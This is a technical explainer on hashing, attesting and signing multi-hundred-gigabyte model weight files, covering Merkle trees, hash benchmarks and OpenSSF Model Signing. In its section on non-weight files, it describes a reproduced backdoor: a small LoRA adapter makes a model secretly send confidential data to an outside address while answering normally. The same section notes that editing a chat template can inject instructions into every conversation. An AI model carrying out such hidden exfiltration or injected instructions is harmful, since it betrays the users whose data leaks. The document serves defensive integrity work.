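# Hashing and integrity-checking very large model weight files at load time

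## Why is it hard to know which weights a server has loaded?

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer obtained by training. The program is often much the same from one model to the next, and most of the differences between models are in the weights. Developers store the weights in files, which a server has to copy into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, before it can answer its first request. An integrity check is meant to establish that the numbers in GPU memory are the ones the developer released, or the ones a provider promised its customers.

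Integrity checks are routine for ordinary software but awkward for model weights. Weight files are so large that just reading them takes a noticeable time, and the server reads them after the security hardware has finished recording what started on the machine.

### Weight files and their size

A weight file holds tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, such as a matrix from one layer of the model. Publishers usually split a large set of weights into several files, called shards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models on protected hardware, lists Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 554 GB. It lists GPT-OSS-120B at 183 GB and the small Gemma 3 270M at 549 MB, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K2.

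Kimi K2 is no longer near the top of that range. Moonshot released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026, and Willison (2026) noted their size that day: 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) in 1.56 TB. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, has 118 files, including 96 weight shards, most of them about 17 GB each. Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight system, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November and also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other open-weight models of 2026 are smaller but still enormous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in 805 GB, according to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*,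 and Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

File size depends on how many weights a model has and how many bits each one uses. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the same model would take up 5.6 TB. Reducing the number of bits, which is called quantization, saves memory and money but usually lowers accuracy. It also produces a file whose bytes don't resemble the original's in any simple way.

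### The path of the bytes

In an ordinary load, the weights pass through several kinds of memory on their way to the GPU. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how long the inference server vLLM takes to start, describes the default route. The server memory-maps the weight files, which means Linux gives it a range of addresses that represent each file's contents. When the server first accesses an address, Linux copies that part of the file from storage into the page cache, the part of main memory that holds recently read file data. Later reads of the same part come from the page cache, unless Linux has dropped the data to free up memory.

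The server next allocates GPU memory and copies the weights into it, either directly from the mapped pages or through a staging buffer (*UMLoad*, 2026). *UMLoad* deals with machines whose CPU and GPU share one memory, where the GPU can use some pages of the file directly as weights, without a second copy. On a server with separate GPU memory, the bytes cross a link from CPU memory to GPU memory, and at least two copies exist for a while.

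A program can also read the file into its own buffer. The library fastsafetensors does this with pinned memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed physical location so that the GPU can copy from it at full speed. *RTP-LLM* (2026), on Alibaba's inference engine, reports that setting up such a buffer takes 600 milliseconds for every 2 GB. Allocating buffers one after another for a 554 GB model would take nearly three minutes, so Alibaba's engine reuses one buffer. Some programs use direct I/O, which bypasses the page cache. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU's memory. The route matters for integrity because a check at one point cannot cover bytes that go around it.

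*InstantInfer* (2026) describes how conventional loaders handle tensors one at a time, reading each from disk into main memory and then copying it to the GPU. Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto four GPUs of an NVIDIA GB300 system. Even with the files already in main memory, the load took 45 to 67 seconds, although the link could have carried each GPU's 217 GB in about 1.2 seconds. They attribute the difference to the handling of tens of thousands of separate tensors. Their own loader, which moves the weights as one block, cut the load time of a smaller DeepSeek model from 20.1 seconds to 0.4. Hashing that adds little to a one-minute load would take up most of the time in a load that otherwise takes half a second.

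The weights also change between disk and GPU memory. Four shares of 217 GB total 868 GB, which is more than the 805 GB on disk. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the loader copying some of the weights to every GPU and rearranging the numbers into the layout that the GPU's programs need. A digest of the files therefore won't match a digest of the weights in GPU memory, even when they have loaded correctly.

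### Digests and attestations

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is one sentence or all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, so two people can check whether they have the same weights by comparing digests, without transferring the files.

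The comparison is reliable only if it is hard to cheat. Since there are more possible files than digests, some different files must have the same digest. Such a pair is a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. For a digest of *n* bits, the best general method takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts, which for SHA-256 is 2<sup>128</sup>, far more than any computer could make. Collision resistance matters most when the publisher is under suspicion, because with a weak function a publisher could prepare two sets of weights with the same digest, release one and serve the other. Simple checksums such as CRC-32 don't prevent this, because anyone can adjust a few bytes of a file to reach a chosen checksum. For very large files, engineers often hash the data in pieces and combine the digests in a Merkle tree, whose root hash identifies the whole file.

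A digest is useful only if a checker can compare it with a reference value, which is the expected digest, obtained from someone the checker trusts. Anyone can compute a reference value for an open-weight model by downloading the published files. A customer of a private model cannot do that, but can still confirm that today's digest matches last month's.

A remote customer cannot hash the server's disk, and an operator who had swapped the weights could simply send back the digest the customer hopes to see. Hardware manufacturers address part of this problem with confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts such a machine's memory so that neither the operator of the physical host nor the hypervisor, the host's software for running virtual machines, can read it or tamper with it. As the machine starts, the processor hashes its startup code and configuration, and each recorded digest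 is called a measurement. The hardware reports these measurements in an attestation, which it signs with a key that the operator does not have. The customer verifies the signature and compares the measurements with reference values. This check also depends on the hash function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an attacker could forge signatures if the signature scheme relies on a hash function that is open to collisions.

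### Why an attestation at launch misses the weights

The measurements cover the state of the machine at launch. Tinfoil's documentation sets out the order of events on its own servers. The processor measures the firmware, the first code to run, and then the Linux kernel with its initial file system. After that the boot code checks a configuration file and mounts the disk that holds the weights, and only at the end does the inference server start and begin to read them. Nothing in this sequence causes the processor to measure the weights themselves. (Tinfoil's servers also check an attestation from each GPU, but they do so to confirm that the GPU is in its confidential mode.)

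The omission is more serious when the program inside the protected environment is a generic loader, which contains no part of any model and receives the weights from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this design for two good reasons. The program must hold no secrets, because all the parties need to be able to inspect it, and a generic loader seldom has to change. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that the same loader can serve different models. Two machines could produce identical measurements while one ran Kimi K2 and the other ran a model a tenth of its size.

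One option is to build the weights into the virtual machine's image, so that the launch measurement covers them. Each model would then need its own image of several hundred gigabytes. Tinfoil considered this but preferred to keep one image for the infrastructure and attach the weights as a separate disk.

The more general remedy is to attest, at launch, both the digest the weights should have and the code that will check the weights against it when they arrive. Both are small and exist before the weights are read. The digest can go on the kernel's command line, which the processor measures along with the kernel, or into a configuration file whose own digest is on that line. Both the digest and the code must be attested, because nothing would use the digest without the code, and the code would accept any reference value the host supplied if the digest weren't fixed. Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap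 does this with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks data from a disk as the kernel reads it.

The attestation shows that the machine started with code that refuses any weights but the expected ones, and the customer infers that the machine has loaded only those weights since. The inference fails if the code has a bug, or if weights can reach the GPU by a route that the code does not check.

### What a check may guard against

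How strong a check has to be depends on who might have changed the bytes. Almost any checksum will catch accidental corruption, such as a download that stops early, a drive that returns a wrong bit, or a copy that includes only 95 of 96 shards. In these cases it hardly matters where the reference value came from or who runs the comparison, because nobody is trying to defeat the check.

Things are different when the suspect is the provider. Here the attacker is the company that runs the service, and it controls the disk, the inference software and whatever the service reports about itself. Its motive would be cost, since a smaller or more heavily quantized model needs fewer GPUs. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. A buyer there sees a model name and a price,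 and neither depends on which file the provider loaded. (K3 itself leaves less room for this than most, as its weights are already down to 4 bits.)

It is unclear how often providers do this. Tinfoil writes that people routinely report wide variation in test results between providers of the same model, but it sells a remedy, and it concedes that accidental misconfiguration can also degrade quality. A digest that the provider computes and reports gives no protection against a dishonest provider. The customer needs a hardware attestation that the provider cannot forge and a way to inspect the code it covers. Even then, a digest of the weights alone would miss some substitutions. For example, a provider can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, without changing the weights.

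The remaining case is a host that alters the disk while the machine runs. This attacker controls the physical server, the hypervisor and the storage, but cannot get into the confidential virtual machine, whose software behaves as intended. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a similar adversary, who fully controls everything outside the protected environment. The attacker might be a cloud company, an intruder in its systems or a dishonest employee. A provider that owns its servers can be both the untrusted provider and the untrusted host.

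A virtual machine reads its disk through the host, which may return different bytes when the machine reads the same block again. Suppose that the server hashes all 554 GB of Kimi K2, finds the right digest, and then reads the files again to load them. If the machine has less than 554 GB of free memory, Linux will have dropped part of the data from the page cache, and the second read will fetch that part from a disk that the attacker controls. Security papers call this gap between check and use, during which someone can change verified data before the program uses them, TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

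## How can hundreds of gigabytes be hashed, and how long does it take?

A server that hashes 554 GB with ordinary SHA-256 gets the hash only after processing the last byte, and by then much of the data may no longer be in main memory. Hashing takes several minutes on a fast processor, and extra cores do not shorten it. Both problems arise because SHA-256 processes its input in order. Engineers avoid them by dividing the data into blocks and hashing each block separately.

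### Why one file keeps one core busy

SHA-256 works through its input 64 bytes at a time. It keeps a running state of 32 bytes, which begins at a fixed value that is the same for everyone. At each step a compression function takes the state and the next 64 bytes, mixes them in 64 rounds of simple operations, and puts out a new state. If *m<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th piece of the input and *f* is the compression function, then

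*x<sub>i</sub>* = *f*(*x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *m<sub>i</sub>*).

The final piece carries padding and the length of the input, and the state after it is the digest.

Each step needs the state produced by the previous one, so the steps must run in order. A 554 GB file takes about 8.7 billion steps. A second core cannot start at the middle of the file, because the state at that point is unknown until the first core has hashed the first half. A 64-core server therefore hashes one file no faster than a single core would.

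When publishers split a large model's weights into shards, they incidentally make it possible to hash the weights in parallel. A program can hash each of Kimi K3's 96 weight shards on a different core. It can then compare the 96 digests individually, or list them in a fixed order and hash the list to get one digest for the whole model, which forms a two-level tree of digests. Because the shards are large, a program that needs one small tensor still has to hash a whole 17 GB shard to check it.

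### Building a tree over 554 GB

A Merkle tree applies the same idea to much smaller pieces and repeats it until one digest remains. The construction used here comes from fs-verity, a Linux feature that checks individual files as the kernel reads them. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes the construction in detail. The example treats Kimi K2's weights as one file of 554 billion bytes.

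The kernel cuts the file into 135,253,907 blocks of 4,096 bytes. The last one holds only 1,024 bytes of data, so the kernel fills the rest of it with zeros. It then computes the SHA-256 digest of every block. Each digest is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit into a 4,096-byte block, and the kernel packs them in order into 1,056,672 hash blocks. It hashes these blocks the same way. Their digests fill 8,256 blocks, the digests of those fill 65, and the last 65 digests fit into a single block. The digest of that block is the root hash.

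| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 135,253,907 | 554 GB |
| First hash level | 1,056,672 | 4.33 GB |
| Second hash level | 8,256 | 33.8 MB |
| Third hash level | 65 | 266 KB |
| Top | 1 | 4 KB |

The four hash levels take up about 4.36 GB, or 0.79% of the data. Each level is about 128 times smaller than the one before, so the total approaches 1/128 + 1/128<sup>2</sup> + …, which is 1/127 of the data.

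The most obvious gain is parallel hashing. No data block's hash depends on another block, so any core can hash any block in any order. Sixteen cores would each hash about 8.5 million blocks. They would have to wait for one another only at the upper levels, which are less than 1% of the work.

A tree also lets a program check one data block without reading the rest of the file. Suppose the program trusts the root hash and has read the data block and the four hash blocks between it and the root. It hashes the top block and compares the result with the root hash. If they match, the program can trust the digests in the top block, one of which covers the next hash block on the path. It hashes that block, compares the result with the digest, and continues down to the data. If every comparison succeeds, the program can use the data immediately, after hashing five blocks, or 20,480 bytes.

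Most checks take less work than that, because Linux keeps hash blocks in memory after verifying them. Eric Biggers (2025), a Linux kernel developer, explains in *Use 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing when supported*, a patch to fs-verity, that the kernel goes up the tree only until it reaches a hash block it has already verified. One hash block at the first level covers 128 data blocks, or 512 KiB of the file. So when a server reads a weight file from front to back, the kernel computes only slightly more than one hash per data block.

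The tree also lets the operator find a damaged block and fetch only those 4,096 bytes again. A mismatched whole-file digest shows only that some part of the 554 GB is bad, so the operator may have to download all of it again.

Updates require little hashing for a similar reason. If a publisher changes one data block, only that block and the four above it need new digests. Replacing 1 GB of weights in place means rehashing about 244,000 data blocks and fewer than 2,000 hash blocks, compared with 135 million data blocks for the whole file. This saving depends on the rest of the data staying in place, since inserting a single byte near the start of the file shifts everything after it and changes nearly every digest. The saving isn't available in fs-verity itself, which makes a file read-only once it has built the tree, but a publisher's own tools could use it.

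### What a root hash leaves ambiguous

A root hash alone does not uniquely identify a file. The top block in the example contains 65 digests (2,080 bytes) followed by zeros. If someone saved that block as a file, the file would fit into one block, so its root hash would be the digest of that block, which is also the root hash of the 554 GB model. Saving all 4.33 GB of the first hash level as a file gives the same root hash. The Linux kernel documentation describes this confusion between a large file and its own hash blocks, and a second one that comes from padding. In the example, anyone could add up to 3,072 zero bytes to the end of the file without changing any digest.

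An attacker would find it hard to turn either trick into a working set of weights, because a file full of digests is not a model and the attacker cannot choose the digests. The danger is greater for a program that accepts single blocks from an untrusted server, along with the hash blocks that are supposed to link them to the root. If the program does not know how deep the tree should be, the server can pass off a hash block as data.

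Recording the file's length removes both ambiguities. fs-verity hashes a small record containing the root hash, the file size and the tree's settings, and uses the resulting digest to identify the file. Two files of the same length have trees of the same shape, so a block at a given position is data in both or a hash block in both. If two different files had the same length and the same root hash, then at some position in their trees, different blocks would have the same digest, which would be a collision in SHA-256.

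The other fix is to hash leaves and inner nodes differently. KangarooTwelve, a hash function with a built-in tree, adds one marker byte to each piece of data before hashing it and a different byte to the final node that gathers the digests (Viguier, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *KangarooTwelve and TurboSHAKE*). The digest of a piece of data then can't serve as the digest of an inner node unless someone finds a collision. KangarooTwelve also writes the number of pieces into the final node, so a reader can't mistake a short tree for a long one.

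### How large should a block be?

With 32-byte digests and blocks of *B* bytes, each hash block holds *B*/32 digests, and the hash tree is about 1/(*B*/32 − 1) the size of the data. For Kimi K2, the tree takes up nearly 18 GB with 1,024-byte blocks, 4.36 GB with 4,096-byte blocks, and about 270 MB with 64 KiB blocks. With 1 MiB blocks, the first level would need only 17 MB of digests, which a program could easily keep in memory.

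However, a program has to read and hash a whole block before it can verify any byte of it. Small blocks therefore suit files that a program reads only in scattered parts. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example of Android application packages, which contain many translations that a particular phone never opens. A model server usually reads nearly every byte in long runs, so blocks of 1 MiB would cause almost no unnecessary reading or hashing.

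The Linux kernel does not allow blocks that large on ordinary servers. Both fs-verity and dm-verity limit a block to the size of a page, the unit in which the kernel manages memory. Pages are 4,096 bytes on x86 processors. Before Linux 6.3, fs-verity required the block size to equal the page size, but it now also accepts smaller blocks, down to 1,024 bytes. The page cache stores data in pages, so this limit lets the kernel verify each page without waiting for neighboring pages. A loader that builds its own tree can use larger blocks.

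A file's root hash depends on the block size and does not equal the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so a checker who has only the digest posted beside a download cannot use it to verify a root hash. To get a reference root, somebody has to download the files, check them against the posted digest, and then build the tree with the agreed settings.

### How fast are the hash functions?

Cryptographers usually give a hash function's speed in processor cycles per byte. Dividing the clock speed by that number gives bytes per second. *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026), from the benchmarking project eBASH, reports results for the fast cores of a 2024 Intel laptop chip. SHA-256 took 2.05 cycles per byte, and BLAKE3, a newer function that also uses a tree internally, took 1.04. The chip has special instructions for SHA-256, which help explain why SHA-512 was slower, at 5.04 cycles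 per byte.

The table adds two older processors from eBASH's collection, one of them a 64-core AMD server chip. It shows the time to hash 554 GB on a single core, calculated from the measurements using the clock speeds in eBASH's list of machines.

| Processor | SHA-256, cycles per byte | SHA-256, GB/s | SHA-256, time | BLAKE3, cycles per byte | BLAKE3, GB/s | BLAKE3, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
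| AMD EPYC 7742 (2019), 2.25 GHz | 2.02 | 1.1 | 8.3 min | 1.66 | 1.4 | 6.8 min |
| Intel Core i7-1165G7 (2020), 2.8 GHz | 2.20 | 1.3 | 7.3 min | 0.51 | 5.5 | 1.7 min |
| Intel Core 5 210H (2024), 2.2 GHz | 2.05 | 1.1 | 8.6 min | 1.04 | 2.1 | 4.4 min |

These are estimates, because processors change their clock speed with load and temperature. eBASH also calculates its long-message speeds from messages of at most about 18,000 bytes, which fit in the processor's cache, whereas a model's weights must be read from main memory. This difference should matter little for one core hashing at 1 or 2 GB/s, but it could matter a good deal when dozens of cores hash at once and compete for memory bandwidth.

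SHA-256 takes nearly the same number of cycles on all three processors, while BLAKE3's count varies by a factor of three. BLAKE3 splits its input into 1,024-byte leaves and hashes several at once on the same core, using vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers together. Of the three processors, only the 2020 Intel chip has the wide vector instructions called AVX-512. Most current Intel and AMD server processors also have them, so the middle row is probably the best guide to BLAKE3's speed on a new server.

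BLAKE3 has this advantage only on long inputs. On the 2024 chip, it took 3.46 cycles per byte for 576-byte messages, compared with 2.33 for SHA-256. At 4,096 bytes, BLAKE3 took 1.34 cycles per byte, which was still slower than on long messages. SHA-256's speed depends much less on length. It processes a 4,096-byte block in 64 steps, plus one for the padding, and eBASH measured 2.09 cycles per byte at that length against 2.05 for long messages. Hashing in blocks of this size therefore takes about 2% longer with SHA-256.

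The tree inside BLAKE3 also lets it divide one file among many cores. *Reasons to prefer blake3 over sha256*, a page of personal notes, states that with 100 times as much data and 100 times as many cores, BLAKE3 takes only a little longer, while SHA-256 takes about 100 times as long. That comparison applies when SHA-256 hashes a whole file, but hashing the blocks of a Merkle tree with SHA-256 spreads the work over many cores just as well. In a system that already has a tree, BLAKE3's advantage is therefore its speed per core, which is only about 20% higher on the EPYC 7742.

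KangarooTwelve is based on SHA-3, the other family of hash functions that the US government has standardized, but uses half as many rounds, which makes the core function about twice as fast. It also hashes the input in a shallow tree. KT128, the main version, cuts the input into pieces of 8,192 bytes and reduces every piece after the first to 32 bytes. It then combines the first piece and all the short results into a final node, and hashes that node to produce the output. Viguier and colleagues argue that KangarooTwelve is secure because the underlying SHA-3 design has survived years of public attacks.

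On processors with SHA-256 instructions, KangarooTwelve has no speed advantage per core. eBASH measured it at 2.62 cycles per byte on the 2024 Intel chip, slower than SHA-256 but more than twice as fast as SHA3-256 at 5.84. It can use many cores and still produce one standard digest for a file of any size. For 554 GB, though, the final node would contain about 2.16 GB of short hashes of the file's pieces, and only one core can hash that node. This would take a couple of seconds, some of which could overlap with the rest of the work. Checking a single piece against the digest would also require all 2.16 GB, so KangarooTwelve is better suited to checking the whole file than to checking separate blocks.

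### Why a faster checksum will not stop an attacker

Much faster hash functions are available when security isn't needed. In the same measurements, komihash, which is in the same class as the popular xxHash, took 0.15 cycles per byte, about 14 times faster than SHA-256. At that speed, one core could hash Kimi K2 in under 40 seconds. Such functions are good enough for detecting accidental corruption, since even a 32-bit checksum misses a random error only about once in 4 billion cases.

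A CRC can't protect a file against an attacker because it is linear. Flipping a particular bit changes the CRC by a fixed pattern, regardless of what the rest of the file contains, and the patterns of several flips combine by XOR. An attacker can change any weights, calculate how the CRC has changed, and then flip other bits whose patterns cancel the difference. Finding those bits for a 32-bit CRC means solving 32 linear equations, which a computer does in an instant. This is easier with weight files than with most files because the lowest bit of a 16-bit weight has almost no effect on the model's output, and a large model has billions of such bits.

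xxHash isn't linear in this way, but its designer built it for speed and did not aim for collision resistance. An attacker can run its simple steps backward from the desired result, which saves guessing. Its common 64-bit version would be too short even if it had no such weakness, since finding a collision for an ideal 64-bit function takes only about 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, a small job for one computer. A secure check therefore costs at least a cryptographic hash of every byte, and the remaining way to save time is to compute that hash more efficiently.

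### Hashing two blocks at once

A modern core can execute several instructions at once if none depends on another's result. SHA-256 allows little of this, because each step depends on the one before. The fs-verity patch already mentioned is part of a series that Biggers posted in September 2025, *Optimize fsverity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing*. The series uses the core's idle capacity by alternating between the instructions for two separate blocks, so that one hash can proceed while the other waits for a result.

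The method needs two messages of equal length, ready at the same time. A Merkle tree suits it because all the tree's blocks are the same size and the kernel usually has many to check. Biggers writes in the patch that adds the new function that many processors can compute two SHA-256 hashes in nearly the time of one. A digest of one whole file gains nothing, because there is no second message to hash alongside it.

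The speedup depends on how many of the special SHA-256 instructions a processor can run at once. Biggers measured it for 4,096-byte messages on six x86 processors. Hashing became 98% faster on an AMD Zen 4 server chip and 64% faster on a newer Zen 5 desktop chip. Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids server chips gained 38%, and the older Ice Lake gained 4%. Biggers attributes Intel's smaller gains to its chip designs, which cannot yet run most of these instructions in parallel. His earlier measurements on Arm processors ranged from an 8% gain on the small Cortex-A55 core to 70% on the large Cortex-X1.

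The Zen 4 chip can run four of the main SHA-256 instructions at once, so processing more than two blocks together might further speed up hashing on it. Biggers stopped at two because hashing more together is difficult in practice and most processors couldn't take advantage of it. Even Zen 5 goes back to running two of the instructions at once.

File reads speed up less than hashing does, because reading a file also involves other work. In an October 2025 patch that brings the method to dm-verity, Biggers reports that it nearly doubles hashing speed on some processors and raises the throughput of cold-cache reads, where the kernel has to check data as it comes from storage, by roughly 35%. He gives the same figure in the fs-verity patch and warns in both that the measurement "jumps around a lot". Neither patch names the storage device or the processors used for the measurement.

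The 35% gain has two plausible explanations. If the kernel alternates between reading data and hashing it, doubling the hashing speed would produce this gain when hashing had taken about half of the total time. If reading and hashing overlap, hashing was probably the bottleneck at first, and storage became the bottleneck once hashing was about a third faster. Either way, hashing accounted for much of the time a verified read took before the change.

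The kernel uses the method only for data blocks. It still hashes the hash blocks one at a time, which hardly matters because they make up less than 1% of the total. fs-verity also builds its trees without this method, because Biggers considered the speed of checking more important. That seems right for model weights, which an operator prepares once and may then load hundreds of times. The fs-verity series went into Linux 6.18, and the dm-verity change entered the kernel later.

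### From hashing speed to load time

What a check adds to a load depends on whether it is a separate job or part of the load. Let *N* be the size of the weights, *r* the rate at which storage delivers them, *h* the rate at which the processor hashes them, and *g* the rate at which the loader moves them into GPU memory. If the loader reads and transfers at the same time, an unchecked load takes about

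*N* / min(*r*, *g*),

because the slower of the two activities sets the pace.

A separate pass reads and hashes all the files before the load begins. In its simplest form it reads a piece, hashes it and only then reads the next, and the total is

*N*/*r* + *N*/*h* + *N* / min(*r*, *g*).

A better program reads the next piece while it hashes the current one, which reduces the first two terms to *N* / min(*r*, *h*). A check inside the load hashes each piece on its way to the GPU, so the data comes from storage only once. Hashing is then one more activity running at the same time as the others:

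*N* / min(*r*, *h*, *g*).

A 16-core AMD EPYC 9124 using all its cores reached 25.87 GB/s for SHA-256, or about 1.6 GB/s per core, according to *openssl_dp-st* (2024), a user-uploaded result on the benchmark site OpenBenchmarking. The cores in such a test work on separate data, so hashing a single file could approach the full rate with a Merkle tree but not with an ordinary digest.

Zhu and colleagues timed a conventional load of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which works out to a transfer rate of 12 to 18 GB/s. Storage speeds vary too much for one figure to be typical, and the 10 GB/s used in this example is an assumption. The total times for 554 GB are then as follows.

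| Method | Hashing on one core | Hashing on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55 s | 55 s |
| Separate pass, reading and hashing in turn | 453 s | 132 s |
| Separate pass, reading and hashing together | 398 s | 111 s |
| Check inside the load | 343 s | 55 s |

With one core, hashing takes most of the time, and every method takes more than five minutes. Hashing two blocks at once would help. If the full 98% gain carried over to the EPYC 9124, a Zen 4 chip, one core would reach about 3.2 GB/s and the check inside the load would take just under three minutes. With 16 cores, hashing is faster than storage, and the check inside the load adds only the time to read the tree, which is an extra 4.36 GB and takes less than half a second. Seven cores would be enough to keep up with storage at 10 GB/s.

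A separate hashing pass still doubles the time in that case, because the server reads everything twice. But if the machine has enough spare memory to keep all 554 GB in the page cache, the second read comes from memory, and the load would take 31 to 46 seconds instead of 55.

Hashing adds less to load time when storage is slower. If the weights arrive at 1 GB/s, an unchecked load takes more than nine minutes, and a single core can hash the data as it arrives without slowing the load. The formula for a check inside the load gives a best case, because it assumes that reading, hashing and transfer overlap perfectly and that the hashing cores have nothing else to do. The loader also needs processor time, and a program that reads a file through a single thread may leave most of the cores idle.

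With very fast loaders, hashing takes up nearly the whole load time unless the GPU does it. The link in Zhu and colleagues' machine could carry roughly 180 GB/s to each GPU. Four such links would transfer Kimi K2 in less than a second, but the 16-core processor would need 21 seconds to hash it. To keep up with one link, SHA-256 would need about 110 cores at 1.6 GB/s each. BLAKE3 would need 33 cores at the AVX-512 chip's 5.5 GB/s each, if main memory could supply data to all of them fast enough.

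## What does checking the files before loading prove?

The most common way to check a model is to run a separate program before the inference server starts. The program hashes every file in the model's directory and compares the digests with a list from the publisher. If they all match, the server starts and loads the files. A match proves that the program read the publisher's bytes. But the server then reads the files again, and whoever controls the disk could give it different bytes.

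### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format for such lists, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts: a list of all the model's files with their digests, and a digital signature that covers the whole list. Both go into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't need to alter the model. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software, maintains the standard tool, model-signing.

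The tool starts by visiting every file in the model's directory. It skips the files that Git, the version-control system, keeps there for its own use. If it meets a symbolic link, which is a file that merely points to another location, it stops with an error unless the user has allowed links. (Users will run into this often, because Hugging Face's download cache consists largely of such links.)

The tool then hashes each file. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256 on whole files by default and also supports BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. For Kimi K3's 118 files, this gives at most 118 digests. The tool can instead be set to split each file into shards of 1,000,000,000 bytes and hash them in parallel, which gives roughly 1,600 digests for K3. The default shard size used to be about 1 MB. In *change default shard size to 1GB*, spencerschrock (2025), who made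 the change, found that larger shards made hashing between 5% and 87% faster, depending on the model, and made the list of digests about a thousand times shorter. With BLAKE3 the tool ignores the shard setting, since BLAKE3 can already use many cores on one file.

Next the publisher signs the list, either with an ordinary private key or certificate or through Sigstore's service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in to the service as a person or an automated build process and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterward, and a publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make. The log would also let an observer discover that a publisher had signed two different versions of a model, but a user who never checked the log would accept either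 one. Google (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the log guarantees every user the same model.

To verify a model, the user must name the key or identity they trust. The tool checks the signature first, then hashes the files again and compares the result with the signed list, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes. Verification fails if any file is changed, missing or extra. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. After someone deletes the model's configuration file, the tool reports a mismatch, even though the weights are intact.

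Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.0.1 fixed a serious bug that let the tool's command-line program report success and exit normally after a failed verification. A startup script that relied on that result would have launched the server with altered weights. A remote customer therefore has reason to want an attestation that covers the exact version of the checking program.

### Files other than the weights

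The 22 files in K3's repository that hold no weights are tiny by comparison, but some files of this kind affect the model's behavior as much as the weights do. A configuration file sets the model's dimensions and how it handles long inputs. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. A chat template adds fixed text around each message, so anyone who can edit it can put an instruction into every conversation. If a model is split into several shards, an index lists which file contains each tensor. Some repositories also include Python code that the loader runs.

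A publisher could sign each of these files separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix signed files from different versions. An old tokenizer and a new set of weights would each pass the check and still not work together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed list for the whole collection.

Additional weights can also do harm without changing any existing file. Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack that uses a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that a server applies on top of a model. The adapter was 35 MB, about 1/16,000 the size of Kimi K2, and training it took one GPU and 270 examples. It caused the model to copy confidential pharmaceutical data to an outside address and then answer the user normally.

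OMS would catch such an adapter if an attacker put it in the model's directory, because the file isn't on the list, but not if the server loads it from somewhere else. Users can also weaken the check by turning on an option, added in version 1.1.0, that tolerates unlisted files. They might do this to stop errors about harmless logs. The publisher, too, can leave files out when signing. The signature records which ones, and the tool can skip them automatically, so a careful user should read that record as well as the result of the check.

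### Who signs models, and who checks them

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the tool on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in the NGC Catalog, its download site (NVIDIA, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). It signs them just before publication, so the signatures can't be used to detect changes made between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool but still calls the feature experimental (IBM, *Signature verification*).

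Few others seem to have followed. According to the summary of a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, developers almost never sign and verify AI models, unlike container images, the packages in which companies deploy server software.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, the system that many companies use to run containers across a group of servers. The add-on inserts a checking container that runs before the inference server, and if verification fails, the server doesn't start. Sigstore describes the add-on as alpha software. Red Hat offered it as a technology preview for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, in March 2026 (*RHSA-2026:4276*) and released the command-line tool for general use in June (*RHSA-2026:24483*).

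The add-on is designed for operators who want to protect themselves, and it gives their customers little assurance. According to Sigstore's *model-validation-operator*, whoever deploys a server can list files to exclude from the check, and these exclusions override the main policy's settings. The add-on can also repeat the check, such as every ten minutes. If a repeated check fails, the add-on logs the error and marks the server as not ready. Kubernetes then normally stops sending requests to the server, but the server keeps running.

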